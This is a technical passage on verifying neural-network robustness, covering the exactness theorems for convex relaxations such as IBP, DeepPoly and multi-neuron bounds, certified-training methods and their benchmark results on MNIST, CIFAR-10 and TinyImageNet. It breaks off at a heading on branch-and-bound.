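ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, so these are the natural functions for testing whether a relaxation is exact. Baader and colleagues determined which classes of one-input functions each relaxation can bound exactly. "Yes" in the table means that every continuous piecewise linear function in the class can be computed by some finite ReLU network for which the relaxation gives exact bounds on every interval.

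| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

For monotone functions under IBP, the network is a sum of ramps. A ramp that rises from 0 at $x_0$ to $\beta$ at $x_1$ is

$$\beta-\rho\Big(\beta-\frac{\beta}{x_1-x_0}\,\rho(x-x_0)\Big).$$

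IBP is exact on each ramp because the input passes through a single chain of operations and is never combined with itself. It is exact on the sum because every ramp is lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end.

A function that is 0 at $x=0$ and rises with slope 3 from 0 to 1 and slope 1 from 1 to 2 has range $[1.5,3.5]$ on the interval $[0.5,1.5]$. The two ramps, one for each piece, have ranges $[1.5,3]$ and $[0,0.5]$, which add up to exactly $[1.5,3.5]$. For the more obvious network, $3\rho(x)-2\rho(x-1)$, interval arithmetic subtracts $[0,1]$ from $[1.5,4.5]$ and gives the wider interval $[0.5,4.5]$.

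DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also certify convex functions exactly, including the absolute value, which is usually written as the network $\rho(x)+\rho(-x)$. On an interval $[l,u]$ that contains zero, with DeepPoly's lower slope fixed at 0, the lower bound is 0, which is exact. The chords that bound the two ReLUs from above add up to the line that joins $|l|$ at the left end to $u$ at the right end, so the upper bound is the larger of $|l|$ and $u$, which is also exact.

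The choice of network still matters for DeepPoly. The absolute value is also $-x+2\rho(x)$, and with a lower slope of 0 this gives a lower bound of $-x$, whose minimum is $-u$. The triangle keeps both lower sides of the ReLU and gives the exact minimum for either network. In general, a convex function with $k$ kinks can be written as a linear function plus one ReLU per kink, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle is precise for all $2^k$ choices. With the lower slope fixed at 0, DeepPoly is precise for only one network, built from a constant and positive multiples of ReLUs. Baader and colleagues suggest that the triangle's larger set of suitable networks could help training if the optimiser can handle the tighter relaxation.

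A multi-neuron relaxation can give exact bounds for every piecewise linear function of one input, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any such function. The relaxation takes the convex hull of the values that all the neurons in that layer can jointly take. The network's output is linear in those values, so its bounds over the hull are exact.

### The maximum of two inputs

One-neuron relaxations cannot exactly certify every convex, nondecreasing function of two inputs. The maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is such a function, and its exact range on a box can be found by evaluating it at two corners. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds on every box. The same is true of every other one-neuron relaxation, since none is tighter than the triangle.

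The earlier example showed that the usual network, $x_2+\rho(x_1-x_2)$, has a loose upper bound. The theorem has to rule out every other network too, including very large ones. It does so by zooming in until they all look the same:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear pieces. Some point on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$ therefore has a neighbourhood in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. On a small enough square around this point, the relaxation also recognises the stable neurons as stable.
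2. Within the square, the inputs of the unstable neurons depend only on $z=x_1-x_2$. A sum of ReLUs of multiples of $z$ can be rewritten as $\gamma z+\alpha\rho(z)$, and the triangle bounds on the new form are at least as tight. The same holds for a ReLU applied to such a sum. Repeating these replacements reduces the whole network to a linear function plus $\alpha\rho(z)$.
3. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is $x_2+\rho(x_1-x_2)$. Its triangle bound is too high on the square, so the original network's bound is too high as well.

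On a square with side $s$ and two corners on the diagonal, $z$ ranges from $-s$ to $s$ and the triangle has height $s/2$ at $z=0$, so the upper bound is too high by at least $s/2$. If a network has many kinks, $s$ may have to be tiny, which is how larger networks can approximate the maximum with ever smaller errors.

The theorem does not cover the whole-input constraints of the previous section, which both this work and that of Mao and colleagues classify as multi-neuron relaxations. With such a constraint, the usual network for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has exact bounds on every box.

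Mao and colleagues extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 by nesting the network as $\max(\max(x_1,x_2),x_3)$ and so on. The inner maximum does not depend on $x_3$, so the possible pairs of their values fill a rectangle. Because a rectangle is convex, the relaxation of the next step starts from the true set of values. The same reasoning works on every smaller box, so the maximum separates the two kinds of relaxation under the strict definition of precision.

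### A barrier for multi-neuron relaxations

Multi-neuron relaxations are still not exact on every network. Mao and colleagues considered the tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time. It takes the set of values that the relaxation allows at one layer and computes the convex hull of these values and the next layer's outputs, for all neurons jointly. Their example has two inputs between $-1$ and 1, two hidden neurons and a final part that computes absolute values with further ReLUs:

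$$u_1=\rho(-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad u_2=\rho(-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad f=|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|.$$

The true minimum of $f$ is 1. If both hidden neurons are active, their values add up to $-2x_1-1$, which is at most 1, so $f\ge2-(u_1+u_2)\ge1$. If either neuron is zero, its absolute value term is 1, so $f\ge1$.

The input $(-1,-1)$ gives hidden values $(2,0)$, and $(-1,1)$ gives $(0,2)$. The convex hull of the possible hidden values contains their midpoint, $(1,1)$, where $f$ is 0. The constraints on later layers have to be sound for every hidden value that the relaxation passes on, and no constraint connects those layers directly to the inputs, so they must allow the output 0 at $(1,1)$. The lower bound is therefore 0. For a classifier with margin $f-\tfrac12$, the true minimum margin is $\tfrac12$, but the relaxation gives $-\tfrac12$ and cannot certify the classifier.

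Multiplying the last layer's weights by $T$ raises the true minimum to $T$ and leaves the bound at 0, so the error can be arbitrarily large. This result is weak by itself because rescaling the output also rescales the margin, so Mao and colleagues also proved that the computed range can be arbitrarily many times wider than the true range.

Their general proof uses a network with effectively one input, which makes it easy to compare with the results above. With $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and $T=1$, it computes

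$$2\,\big|\rho(x+1)-1\big|+2\,\big|\rho(x)-\tfrac12\big|.$$

The hidden values are $(0,0)$ at $x=-1$ and $(2,1)$ at $x=1$. Their midpoint, $(1,\tfrac12)$, makes the output 0, whereas the true minimum is 1. But on this interval the same function is

$$1+2\rho(-x)+4\rho(x-\tfrac12),$$

and even IBP finds its minimum of 1, since neither ReLU term can be negative. The triangle bounds this second network exactly on every interval, because the function is convex. The failure thus comes from the way in which the first network computes the function, and a much weaker relaxation succeeds on a better network.

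### Why constraining more layers does not help

A relaxation could constrain several consecutive layers jointly. If it covers all $L$ layers of a network, it computes the convex hull of the inputs and outputs directly and is exact, but computing this hull is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues proved that covering a fixed share of the layers below 100%, such as 90%, is not enough for exactness.

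The construction inserts dummy layers into the two-input example, between the hidden values $(u_1,u_2)$ and the final part of the network. Each dummy layer copies its input, which a ReLU does because the hidden values are nonnegative. The original network has five layers if affine maps and ReLUs count separately, so adding 55 dummy layers gives 60. A relaxation that covers 90% of them constrains 54 consecutive layers at a time, so no group can include layers from both sides of the dummy layers. The relaxation can therefore link the first part of the network to the final part only through the copied hidden values, and the tightest set it can give for these is the convex hull of their possible values. That hull still contains the point $(1,1)$, so the lower bound is again at most 0.

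A verifier could defeat this construction by first deleting the dummy layers, which are easy to spot, but the theorem applies to relaxations of the unmodified network. It holds without assumptions such as P ≠ NP, even with unlimited computation for each group of layers. A similar argument works for sigmoid, tanh and every other non-polynomial activation function.

Mao and colleagues call the result a universal convex barrier and conclude that no verifier based solely on convex relaxation is complete, but their proof covers only relaxations that constrain part of the network's depth at a time. The completely positive relaxation of the previous section constrains all layers jointly and is exact for every ReLU network, though intractable.

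### Rewriting the network, and the order of the quantifiers

The failure depends on the network, so one remedy is to rewrite the network. Mao and colleagues state that for any ReLU network and any fixed convex polytope of inputs, another network computes the same function on that polytope and has exact bounds under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. Their construction adds neurons to every hidden layer to carry a copy of the input forward. The last hidden layer then contains the input, and they argue that its relaxation can relate the output directly to the input.

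Their own example exposes a gap in this argument. With the copied inputs included, the hidden values are $(2,0,-1,-1)$ for the input $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,2,-1,1)$ for $(-1,1)$. The real network never produces their midpoint, $(1,1,-1,0)$, since the first two hidden values at the input $(-1,0)$ are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. But the midpoint lies in the convex hull, so the relaxation allows it, and the later layers compute the output 0 from it. The lower bound is therefore still at most 0 instead of 1. Copying the input forward does not help, because the later layers do not test whether the hidden values match the copy.

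The theorem is nevertheless true as stated, for a simpler reason. If $m$ and $M$ are the minimum and maximum of $f$ over the chosen region, one can clip the output to this range:

$$M-\rho\big(M-m-\rho(f(x)-m)\big).$$

Clipping does not change the function's values on the region, and it forces the computed bounds to lie between $m$ and $M$. Since the bounds must also contain the true range $[m, M]$, they are exact, even under IBP. This is not a practical verification method, because building the network requires knowing $m$ and $M$.

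For the maximum of two inputs on the square $[0,1]^2$, clipping at 1 is enough:

$$1-\rho\Big(1-\big(x_2+\rho(x_1-x_2)\big)\Big).$$

IBP bounds the inner sum by $[0,2]$ and the whole expression by $[0,1]$, which is exact. On the smaller square $[0,\tfrac12]^2$, it bounds the inner sum by $[0,1]$, so the clipping has no effect and the upper bound is 1, although the true maximum is $\tfrac12$. The triangle relaxation lowers this bound to $\tfrac34$. The theorem that no network for the maximum has exact one-neuron bounds therefore holds only if the same network must work on every box, and not if a single box is chosen in advance.

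Rewriting makes both one-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations exact when the input region is fixed before the network is chosen. Mao and colleagues present rewriting as able to help multi-neuron relaxations but not one-neuron ones. However, their positive theorem fixes the input region first, and the negative theorem for one-neuron relaxations does not.

| Result | Relaxation | What the proof establishes |
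|---|---|---|
| Approximation theorem (2019) | IBP | For each function and error, one network is nearly exact on every box |
| Mirman and colleagues | IBP | Every network for the absolute value fails on some interval |
| One-input results of Baader and colleagues | as in the table above | For each function in the class, one network is exact on every interval |
| Maximum of two inputs | one-neuron | Every network for the maximum fails on some box |
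| Barrier of Mao and colleagues | multi-neuron, below full depth | For each input region, some network has bounds that are wrong by any chosen amount |
| Rewriting theorem | multi-neuron, and also IBP | For each function and each input region, some network is exact on that region |

Multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage under the stricter requirement, because they can be exact on every box for the nested maximum and for any function that one hidden layer can represent. The proofs do not show whether this extends to every piecewise linear function of several inputs.

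Splitting the input region into smaller pieces can also restore exactness without changing the network. A later section discusses how many pieces this takes.

### What this means for certified accuracy

Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the poor results of certified training. When they wrote, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The theorem is too weak to explain such a gap, because a certificate requires only a positive lower bound on the margin, not an exact one. In the three-point example, the inexact bound loses a small amount of radius next to the decision boundary, and a different network can make that loss arbitrarily small.

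The approximation theorem, by contrast, gives a positive result for any binary classifier that is robust on a finite test set. Let $\gamma$ be the classifier's smallest worst-case margin over those inputs. A network that approximates the classifier with $\delta<\gamma$ has a positive IBP bound at every test input, so its certified accuracy on the set is 100%. More generally, for any accurate network there is another that is as accurate and whose robustness IBP can certify almost as well as an exact verifier could certify the original. The 2019 paper concludes that if training fails to find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful.

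A relaxation can still fail. The known constructions are exponentially large, and the hardness result of Wang and colleagues rules out an efficient general conversion. The theorem for one hidden layer shows that limiting the architecture can substantially reduce the certified radius, and real networks are always limited in size. None of these results establishes how much certified accuracy a network of a given size can reach on real images.

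Some evidence also suggests that exact representation is not the main difficulty. The impossibility proof for IBP relies on activations that never decrease. If the absolute value is used as an activation, IBP bounds it exactly in one step. Mirman and colleagues tried such activations in preliminary experiments and found that they made neither training nor certification easier.

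## Training networks on relaxed bounds

Certified training is a practical way to look for accurate networks that a relaxation can certify. It minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it favours networks that are both robust and easy to certify.

### From margin bounds to a training loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, depends only on the margins. If $m_j$ is the margin against rival class $j$, the loss is $\ln(1+\sum_j e^{-m_j})$, which is the logistic loss when there is only one rival. For each training example, certified training takes four steps:

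1. Propagate bounds from the perturbation set through the network, using IBP or another relaxation.
2. Compute a lower bound $\underline m_j$ on the margin against each rival class.
3. Put these bounds into the loss in place of the margins, which gives $\overline L=\ln\big(1+\sum_j e^{-\underline m_j}\big)$.
4. Differentiate $\overline L$ with respect to the weights and take a gradient step.

The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because every margin is at least its lower bound throughout the perturbation set and the loss falls as any margin grows. It can exceed the worst-case loss even if every $\underline m_j$ is exact, since the smallest margins against two rival classes may occur at different inputs. Step 4 is ordinary backpropagation, because fast methods compute the bounds from sums, products, absolute values and similar operations.

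Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, $h=\max(0,w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, with weights $(1,-1)$, and its margin is $2h-0.5$. At the input $(0.8,0.3)$ the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the lower bound on the pre-activation is

$$0.8w_1+0.3w_2-0.1\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big)=0.3,$$

so the margin bound is 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.64. The margin at the original input has derivatives 1.6 and 0.6 with respect to the two weights, and the margin bound has derivatives 1.4 and 0.8. A step that raises the bound therefore increases the positive weight less and moves the negative weight towards zero faster. The bound acts as a penalty on large weights, as the dual norm does for a linear classifier.

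With the weights fixed, the attacker's relaxed problem is easy to solve because the bound has a closed form or is the optimal value of a convex problem. The trainer's problem is still non-convex because the bound contains products of weights from different layers.

Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at an input $x_{\text{adv}}$ that an attack has found. For any network,

$$L(x_{\text{adv}})\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(x')\;\le\;\overline L.$$

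Lowering $\overline L$ far enough guarantees a low worst-case loss, but lowering the left side does not. Adversarial training also has no term that makes the bounds tight. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared adversarial training with IBP training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, using CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. After training on PGD attacks, the network classified 88.67% of test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong set of attacks, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. After IBP training, the network classified only 67.49% correctly, and 56.10% under attack, but the verifier certified 55.99%, almost every image that the network still classified correctly under attack.

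Certified training usually starts with $\varepsilon=0$ and increases it gradually, because IBP bounds on an untrained network are very loose. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculated how loose they are for two linear layers with random Gaussian weights. With 500 hidden neurons, the IBP intervals are on average about 18 times as wide as the true ranges. This ratio grows with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth.

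### The paradox of tighter relaxations

Several groups found that training with a tighter relaxation produces worse networks, even though such a relaxation gives a lower value of $\overline L$ for the same network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this systematically by training the same networks with five relaxations and certifying each with the relaxation used to train it. Two of the five are hybrids. hBox treats affine layers and stable neurons exactly and uses intervals only for unstable neurons. CROWN-IBP computes the neuron ranges with IBP and the final margins with CROWN.

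The table shows tightness on an MNIST network with ordinary training, measured as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The last two columns relate to the explanation below.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Certified, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=8/255$ | Continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
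| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

IBP is the loosest relaxation and gave the best result in both columns. In one of the other tests, CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 percentage points, but no tighter relaxation beat it consistently.

The cause seems to be the optimisation. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. With the weights that give the highest certified accuracy under IBP, hBox certifies every example that IBP does, so its own best weights must do at least as well. A perfect optimiser would therefore never get a worse result from hBox on the training examples. The table shows test accuracy, so a difference in generalisation could also contribute. However, the ranking stayed the same when Jovanović and colleagues changed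 the initialisation, the regularisation, the learning rate, the optimiser and the amount of training data.

### Discontinuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of the relaxed loss as a function of the weights. One is discontinuity, which already appears in the network $\max(0,x+w)+1$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. For a weight $w$ between $-1$ and 1 the neuron is unstable, and the lower bounds on the output are

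$$\text{IBP: } 1,\qquad \text{Fast-Lin: } \tfrac12(1+w^2),\qquad \text{CROWN: } \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\le 0,\\ w & \text{if } w>0.\end{cases}$$

At $w=0$, CROWN's lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1, and the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the network changes smoothly. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop, so a gradient step can cross it and land in a much worse region.

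hBox has jumps for a different reason. Suppose two neurons both compute $\max(0,x+w)$ and the output is their difference, which is always zero. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as independent and gives a lower bound of $-1-w$, which approaches $-2$ as $w$ approaches 1. At $w=1$ both neurons become stable, hBox handles them exactly and the bound jumps to 0. IBP stays at $-2$ from there on. The discontinuity thus arises because hBox is tighter than IBP on one side of the jump.

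The other property is sensitivity, which concerns how the output bound varies with $\delta$ when the first layer's weights move a distance $\delta$ along the gradient. For IBP, the bound is a piecewise linear function of $\delta$. Fast-Lin and CROWN multiply by slopes such as $u/(u-l)$, which depend on the weights, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. With two hidden layers of $M$ neurons, the degree is at most $6M^2$, or 60,000 for $M=100$. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

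Each tighter relaxation in the table has at least one of these defects, but five relaxations are too few to establish a cause. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, in which they loosened IBP by widening every interval by a constant $\omega$ at each ReLU. With $\omega=1.5$, certified accuracy on MNIST was 77.3%. In a second version, the widening jumped between 0 and $\omega$ as the bounds changed, so the intervals were never looser than in the first. Certified accuracy was 79.6% with few jumps but 11.3% with a thousand times as many, which is about the accuracy of a network that labels every test image a 1. Frequent discontinuities can therefore ruin training even when the bounds are tighter, while a few do little harm.

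Jovanović and colleagues constructed many variants of the relaxations in the table to repair their defects, but removing one defect often worsened another or made the bound looser. None of the variants produced better networks than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should help the tighter relaxations. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights:

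$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[L(\theta+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable even where $L$ jumps, and its shallow local minima become shallower or disappear. The right amount of smoothing depends on the loss. On one small network, smoothing with $\sigma=5\cdot10^{-5}$ removed a bad local minimum of the CROWN loss, but a $\sigma$ ten times larger left the loss almost flat.

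Balauca and colleagues' first method estimates the gradient of $L_\sigma$ without differentiating $L$. It draws random changes $\eta$, compares the losses at $\theta+\eta$ and $\theta-\eta$, and moves $\theta$ towards the changes that lower the loss. The table gives the certified accuracy of a three-layer network after ordinary gradient training and after this smoothed training. They used the same strong verifier for every network, regardless of the relaxation used to train it.

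| Relaxation | MNIST, 0.1: gradient | smoothed | CIFAR-10, 2/255: gradient | smoothed | CIFAR-10, 8/255: gradient | smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 37.69% | 34.09% | 25.72% | 21.75% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 35.75% | 37.51% | 22.66% | 21.40% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 36.72% | 38.95% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

At the two smaller radii, smoothing moves CROWN from performing worse than IBP to giving the best result in the table. At 8/255, CROWN is the best of the smoothed methods, but ordinary IBP training is 3.5 points better. The experiment therefore supports the explanation at small radii and leaves the paradox unresolved at large ones. The smoothed runs started from adversarially trained networks and the gradient runs did not, which complicates comparisons between the two kinds of training but not comparisons between relaxations under smoothing.

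The method is very slow. For a network with only 5,200 weights, one training run with 256 loss evaluations per step took 304 GPU hours, and a run with 1,024 evaluations per step took 1,192 GPU hours. A second method averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed weights, and is up to 40 times faster. This second method is less closely tied to the theory, since the gradients on either side of a jump contain no information about the jump. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about discontinuity in particular.

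Balauca and colleagues used the faster method to train five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was 54.91% for CROWN with smoothing, 53.16% for CROWN without smoothing and 45.36% for IBP, so the paradox did not appear on this network even without smoothing. They expected tightness to matter more in deeper networks, where IBP's errors accumulate. At 8/255, IBP reached 29.12% and smoothed CROWN 25.25%. When they continued training the IBP-trained network with smoothed CROWN, certified accuracy rose slightly to 29.25%. They suspect that large radii require the strong regularisation that IBP provides.

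A wider five-layer network reached 59.34% at 2/255, more than the much larger CNN7 achieves with plain IBP training. Smoothing only doubles the computation needed for CROWN training, but computing CROWN bounds for CNN7, which has 17 million weights, required too much computation.

### What IBP training does to a network

For two linear layers, the true output radii are $|W_2W_1|\varepsilon$ and the IBP radii are $|W_2||W_1|\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the vector of input radii. Mao et al. (2023) call the ratio of the true radii to the IBP radii the propagation tightness. It equals 1 when IBP is exact, which requires all paths from a given input to a given output to have the same sign, so that nothing cancels.

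This condition severely limits what the network can compute. If no weight is zero, the weights of any one hidden neuron determine the sign of every input's effect on every output. The network cannot have one output that depends on $x_1+x_2$ and another that depends on $x_1-x_2$, because $x_1$ would have to affect both outputs in the same direction and $x_2$ in opposite directions. For a network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when $d=10$.

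Training on IBP bounds pushes networks close to this condition. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, a four-layer network had a tightness of 0.001 and an ordinary accuracy of 81.2% after PGD training, compared with 0.803 and 63.0% after IBP training. At 8/255, IBP training gave a tightness of 0.977 and an ordinary accuracy of 42.2%. For a smaller network, Mao and colleagues found that below a radius of about 0.005, the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of IBP training, and certified accuracy was lower than with PGD training. Above about 0.01, certified accuracy was higher with IBP training.

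IBP training also reduces the number of unstable neurons, which makes a network easier to verify. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling inputs from each perturbation set and recording which neurons switched between active and inactive. For MNIST networks trained and tested at $\varepsilon=0.1$, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as the best adversarial training method.

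One way to stabilise a neuron is to keep it permanently inactive, which may waste capacity. Inactive neurons alone are a poor explanation for the accuracy that IBP training loses, though, because two newer methods switched off more neurons than IBP on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and still had higher ordinary and certified accuracy.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Since the attack loss is too low and the IBP loss is too high, most recent methods train on a loss in between. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) presents SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around the worst input that an attack finds. Suppose a pixel has value 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the small box has 0.4 times the full radius. If the attack moves the pixel to 0.6, SABR centres the interval at 0.56, so it covers 0.52 to 0.60 and stays within the permitted range. The smaller box accumulates much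 less error as it passes through the network. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues (2023) measured a tightness of 0.182 after SABR training, compared with 0.803 after IBP. Ordinary accuracy was 75.6% and certified accuracy 57.7%, both higher than with IBP.

MTL-IBP is simpler still. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, took a weighted average of the two losses:

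$$L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,\overline L,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" calls a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously and monotonically from the attack loss to the certified loss. SABR has this property, with the relative size of the box as the parameter. So does CC-IBP, which averages the margins before applying the loss, whereas MTL-IBP averages the losses. Suppose there is one rival class, the margin under attack is 1, the IBP bound on the margin is $-10$, and the bound has weight $\alpha=0.05$ in the average. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.80, while CC-IBP gives an average margin of 0.45 and a loss of 0.49. Because the loss is convex in the margin, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss for the same $\alpha$.

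For intermediate values of the parameter, these losses are not guaranteed to be upper or lower bounds on the worst-case loss. The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained. The parameter controls how easy the network is to verify. De Palma and colleagues found that the value that best approximated the worst-case loss did not necessarily give the best combination of accuracy and robustness.

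### A comparison under equal tuning

By 2024 the published scores for these methods were hard to compare, because each group had used its own training schedule, settings and verifier. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues retrained six certified training methods on the same architecture, tuned each one systematically and certified all the networks with the same verifier. They also corrected an error in how several implementations handled batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using averages over a batch of examples. The table compares the earlier certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the new ones.

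| Method | 2/255: earlier | CTBench | 8/255: earlier | CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

IBP gained more from tuning than the newer methods. At 2/255 MTL-IBP still leads IBP by more than 8 points, but at 8/255 the lead is only 0.13 points. The newer methods still retain more ordinary accuracy at 8/255, with 54.28% for MTL-IBP and 48.51% for IBP. CROWN-IBP is better than IBP at the small radius and worse at the large one, which agrees with the smoothing experiments.

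### Certified accuracy in 2026

The best results for ReLU networks now come from distillation, in which one network (the student) learns partly from the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher here is an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. It is accurate and resists attacks but is hard to certify.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP and keeps the IBP term. The student is trained to match, on an attacked input, the class probabilities that the teacher gives to the original input. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1, the target margin is $\ln 9\approx2.2$. Melis and colleagues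 suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which adds a distillation term to CC-IBP. The term trains the student to match the teacher's activations just before the final layer, using both the student's activations under attack and their IBP bounds. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy for both methods. All the networks are versions of CNN7, and the figures for normal training come from CTBench.

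| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ordinary accuracy only | 91.27% | 91.27% | 47.96% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes, which is why even the normally trained network is wrong more than half the time. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in each column, and CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

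The differences in certified accuracy are small compared with the effect of tuning. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own setup, it certified 59.80% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, nearly 5 points below De Palma's result. They acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap. De Palma's comparison of CC-Dist with CC-IBP is better evidence that distillation helps, because it repeats both methods under the same conditions. Distillation raised average certified accuracy by 0.9 points at 2/255 and 1.2 points on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 it raised ordinary accuracy by about a point but made no clear difference to certified accuracy.

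### Explanations for the remaining gap

Weak verification accounts for little of the gap. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's network withstood attacks on 36.69% of images and the verifier certified 35.84%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. At 2/255, it could add at most 3.3 points. Researchers will need better networks to certify many more images.

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy even though it does not aim to make networks certifiable. In CTBench, the best adversarially trained CNN7 networks had an ordinary accuracy of 89.18% at 2/255 and 78.95% at 8/255, which is 2 and 12 points lower than with normal training. AD-CERT loses a further 10 and 25 points. Most of the total loss therefore comes from making the network certifiable, although the attacks may have missed weaknesses in the adversarially trained networks, in which case some of the further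 loss could come from added robustness.

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues compared six certified MNIST networks on the same 10,000 test images. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, 452 of the images had no certificate from any network. If the networks' errors were independent, there would be almost no such images. CTBench concludes that some images are intrinsically difficult. However, all six training methods use IBP, so the images might be difficult only for networks trained this way. Similar patterns on other architectures and datasets make it less likely that the result is peculiar to one network, but they do not rule out a shared effect of IBP.

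The difficulty of the task cannot fully explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture instead of ReLUs, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% and an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. Both are higher than AD-CERT's, so at least 4.5 points more certified accuracy is attainable. The upper bounds on any classifier's robust accuracy, based on conflicting images, are also well above what trained networks achieve.

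SortNet's lead could mean that ReLU networks are not expressive enough, and De Palma suspects that they have fundamental limitations at this radius. The expressiveness theorems allow such a limit at practical network sizes but do not support one for networks of unrestricted size, since even IBP can certify arbitrarily good approximations. The sign condition for exact IBP bounds also suggests a limit, because networks trained at 8/255 come very close to meeting it. But the condition restricts only networks with nearly exact IBP bounds, which a stronger verifier does not need.

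Larger networks achieve much higher certified accuracy up to the size of CNN7, but the gains beyond that are small. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rises from 56.36% on the wide five-layer network to 64.41% on CNN7. In the 2023 experiments of Mao and colleagues, doubling the width of CNN7 raised SABR's certified accuracy from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. Adding layers worked less well than widening the network. With IBP training, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers and then fell. Since a deeper network can represent more functions, this decline suggests a problem with the loss or the optimiser rather than a shortage of capacity.

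The evidence that these networks are hard to optimise is strongest at small radii. Smoothing, tuning and distillation all raised certified accuracy there without changing the architecture, so earlier training methods had failed to find better networks of the same size. None of these changes helped much at 8/255, where certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose only from 34.97% for IBP in 2021 to 35.84% for AD-CERT in 2026. No experiment has yet established whether this is a limit of ReLU networks of this size or a failure of training to find the right weights.

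## Exact answers by splitting, and the size of network that can be certified

When a relaxation fails to decide a case, a verifier can divide the case into parts and relax each part separately. The neurons' ranges are smaller within a part, so the same relaxation is tighter there. Repeated splitting can turn an incomplete relaxation into a complete verifier, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

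### Branch-and-bound

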